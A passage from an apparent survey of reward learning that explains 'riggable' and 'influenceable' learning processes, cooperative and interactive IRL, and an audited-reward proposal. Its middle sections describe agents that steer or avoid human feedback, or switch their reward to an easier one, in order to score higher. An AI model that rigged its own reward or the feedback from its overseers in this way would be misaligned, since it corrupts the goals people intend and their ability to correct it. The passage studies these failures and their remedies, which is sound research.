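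In some rounds of a repeated cycle, the designer could give the expert a task whose reward is known, such as delivering as many cups as possible, and measure the expert's mistakes, which ordinary rounds don't reveal. The measurements would help only if the expert made the same kinds of mistake when pursuing their own goals, and these experiments included no real people.

### When a learner gains by steering the expert

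The policy affects the evidence from which the reward is learned, even with a perfect model of the expert. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward while acting and tries to score highly on whatever reward it ends up with.

Let h be the full history of what the agent did and saw, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the learning process considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected result

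$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, which means that the agent can push the result in a particular direction.

A stricter condition is that the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. With μ for a possible environment, the process is *uninfluenceable* if

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

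and *influenceable* if no such formula fits.

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to choose. In a grid version, the agent can collect money, worth 10 points under the "banker" reward, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point under the "doctor" reward. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. The answer from the first parent the agent asks determines which reward applies, and if it asks neither, its reward is the average of the two. The father is closer than the mother, but the experiment treats the mother's answer as correct.

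| What the agent knows in advance | Learning process | What the agent does | Score by its own reward | Score by the correct reward | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
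| Parents agree, either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking and takes the money, because half of its reward still comes from the banker's goal until someone answers. When the parents disagree, it walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, although going straight to the money would be better under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards produces this kind of waste, in which the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than another policy under every reward it might learn.

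An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change this so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by making the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

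If the learning process is uninfluenceable, an agent gains nothing by trying to steer it, because its actions can only help it learn about a reward that is already fixed. Expert correction doesn't automatically meet this condition. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

In most of the cycles in earlier sections, however, training gives the policy no incentive to rig the process. RL maximises the reward fitted in the previous round and gives the policy no credit for the reward it will receive in the next one. The policy still affects the expert's data, but training doesn't reinforce actions for that effect. The incentive would appear if training rewarded results across several rounds. A similar incentive arises when the expert's reaction is itself the reward, as in methods that teach a policy to avoid interventions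 without doing the task.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a *counterfactual* reward as a remedy. The agent's target is the reward the process would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default is to ask the mother, so asking the father or nobody doesn't change the target. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent has to work out what would have happened under the default policy. Designers would also need to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely before the agent starts.

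### When influence is useful

The expert's reactions to a learner can also carry information that independent demonstrations don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model reward learning as a game, called cooperative IRL, in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows what that reward is, so they have a reason to teach it to the robot.

In one of their examples, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the person made one of each instead, they would lose 0.02 points, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50 points.

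A robot that mistook this lesson for ordinary expert behaviour would infer that the person values the two items exactly equally. The error is small here, but it shows how a robot can misread teaching as a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach in this way even if the robot's software is built on the assumption that they won't.

The robot in this game strongly affects what the person does, but it can't change the person's reward. If it models the person correctly and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, its learning process is uninfluenceable. So the robot's effect on the person's behavior doesn't corrupt the objective by itself. The danger comes from effects that the robot's model leaves out, for example if the person's answers change with the wording of the question.

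Cooperative IRL assumes that the person knows their own reward, that it doesn't change, and that the robot's prior includes that reward. The best joint solution also requires the two to coordinate their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how they would arrive at matching policies by themselves.

The learner can also use its influence to create informative situations. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which a simulated person moves a cart towards three prizes whose locations only the person knows. At each step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart. The person sees the learner's policy before each attempt, so the learner in effect chooses the maze when it chooses its policy.

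If the person responds optimally and the learner can create any dynamics, there is some policy for which the person's response determines the whole reward, except for its scale and a constant. The learner doesn't know in advance which policy this is, but it can test any candidate reward in a single attempt. Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that being able to create any dynamics is a very strong assumption.

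In their simulations, the learner didn't need that much power. With an optimal person, it did much better after a few attempts than a learner that had seen only the response to its first policy. With a Boltzmann person, repeating the same policy improved the estimate of the reward, but trying new policies improved it much more.

Their model requires a person who knows the dynamics, understands the learner's whole policy, and responds either optimally or according to the Boltzmann formula. A real person might forget which doors will open and take a detour, and the learner would wrongly treat the detour as evidence of a preference, as in the spill example.

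### A separate reward that people audit

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose taking the policy out of reward recovery altogether. A model learns from expert data how closely a state resembles the states that experts visit, and an adjustable function turns this score into a reward. Leaving out a factor that changes the reward's weight over time, training maximises

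$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{expert data}}\big[g(E(s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{negative examples}}\big[g(E(s))\big]$$

where E(s) is the model's score and g is the adjustable function. The negative examples are optional.

People then maintain the reward through a repeated procedure called the *Alignment Flywheel*:

1. People set constraints that the reward must respect, and software checks how well the data cover the relevant situations.
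2. A "red team" of automated agents searches for states with wrong scores, while a "blue team" directs it to areas it has missed.
3. Software groups the suspected errors and shows an expert the most important ones.
4. The expert or an automated agent proposes a correction, such as new data or a change to g. Software tests whether it causes new errors, and the expert gives final approval.

This would prevent some of the problems described in earlier sections. The reward wouldn't fade as the policy approached the expert, as it does in GAIL, and developers could use the same reward to train many policies. A policy also couldn't change the reward during its own training. But the blue team looks for gaps partly by watching policies in use, so policies would still affect which errors people find.

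The proposal doesn't solve the problem of misread mistakes. Its reward measures resemblance to expert data, so it would probably be high for walking fast with a full cup, which the person did on 62% of trips. An auditor who knew the true risk could correct this, but one who shared the person's false belief would not.

It is also unclear how much a corrected reward could do. Malomgré and Simoens would normally add it to the main reward as potential-based shaping, which guides learning without changing which policy is best, so it couldn't repair a main reward that was wrong. For unsafe policies they suggest a direct penalty, which can change the best policy but also allows RL to increase the reward by exploiting any errors the audit missed. Editing the reward may be difficult too, since a local change to a neural network can make its scores less accurate elsewhere.

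The proposal appeared in a conference track for early-stage ideas, and its only demonstration is a toy three-dimensional world in which the procedure finds and corrects one wrongly scored area. Malomgré and Simoens report no measurements or comparisons with other methods. The closest evidence comes from PARED, where a designer could spot the frozen reward's reliance on length and remove it by hand, but that reward had only eight features. Researchers could test the Flywheel on a large network by planting known errors in the expert data, counting how many the auditors find, and training new policies on the corrected reward.
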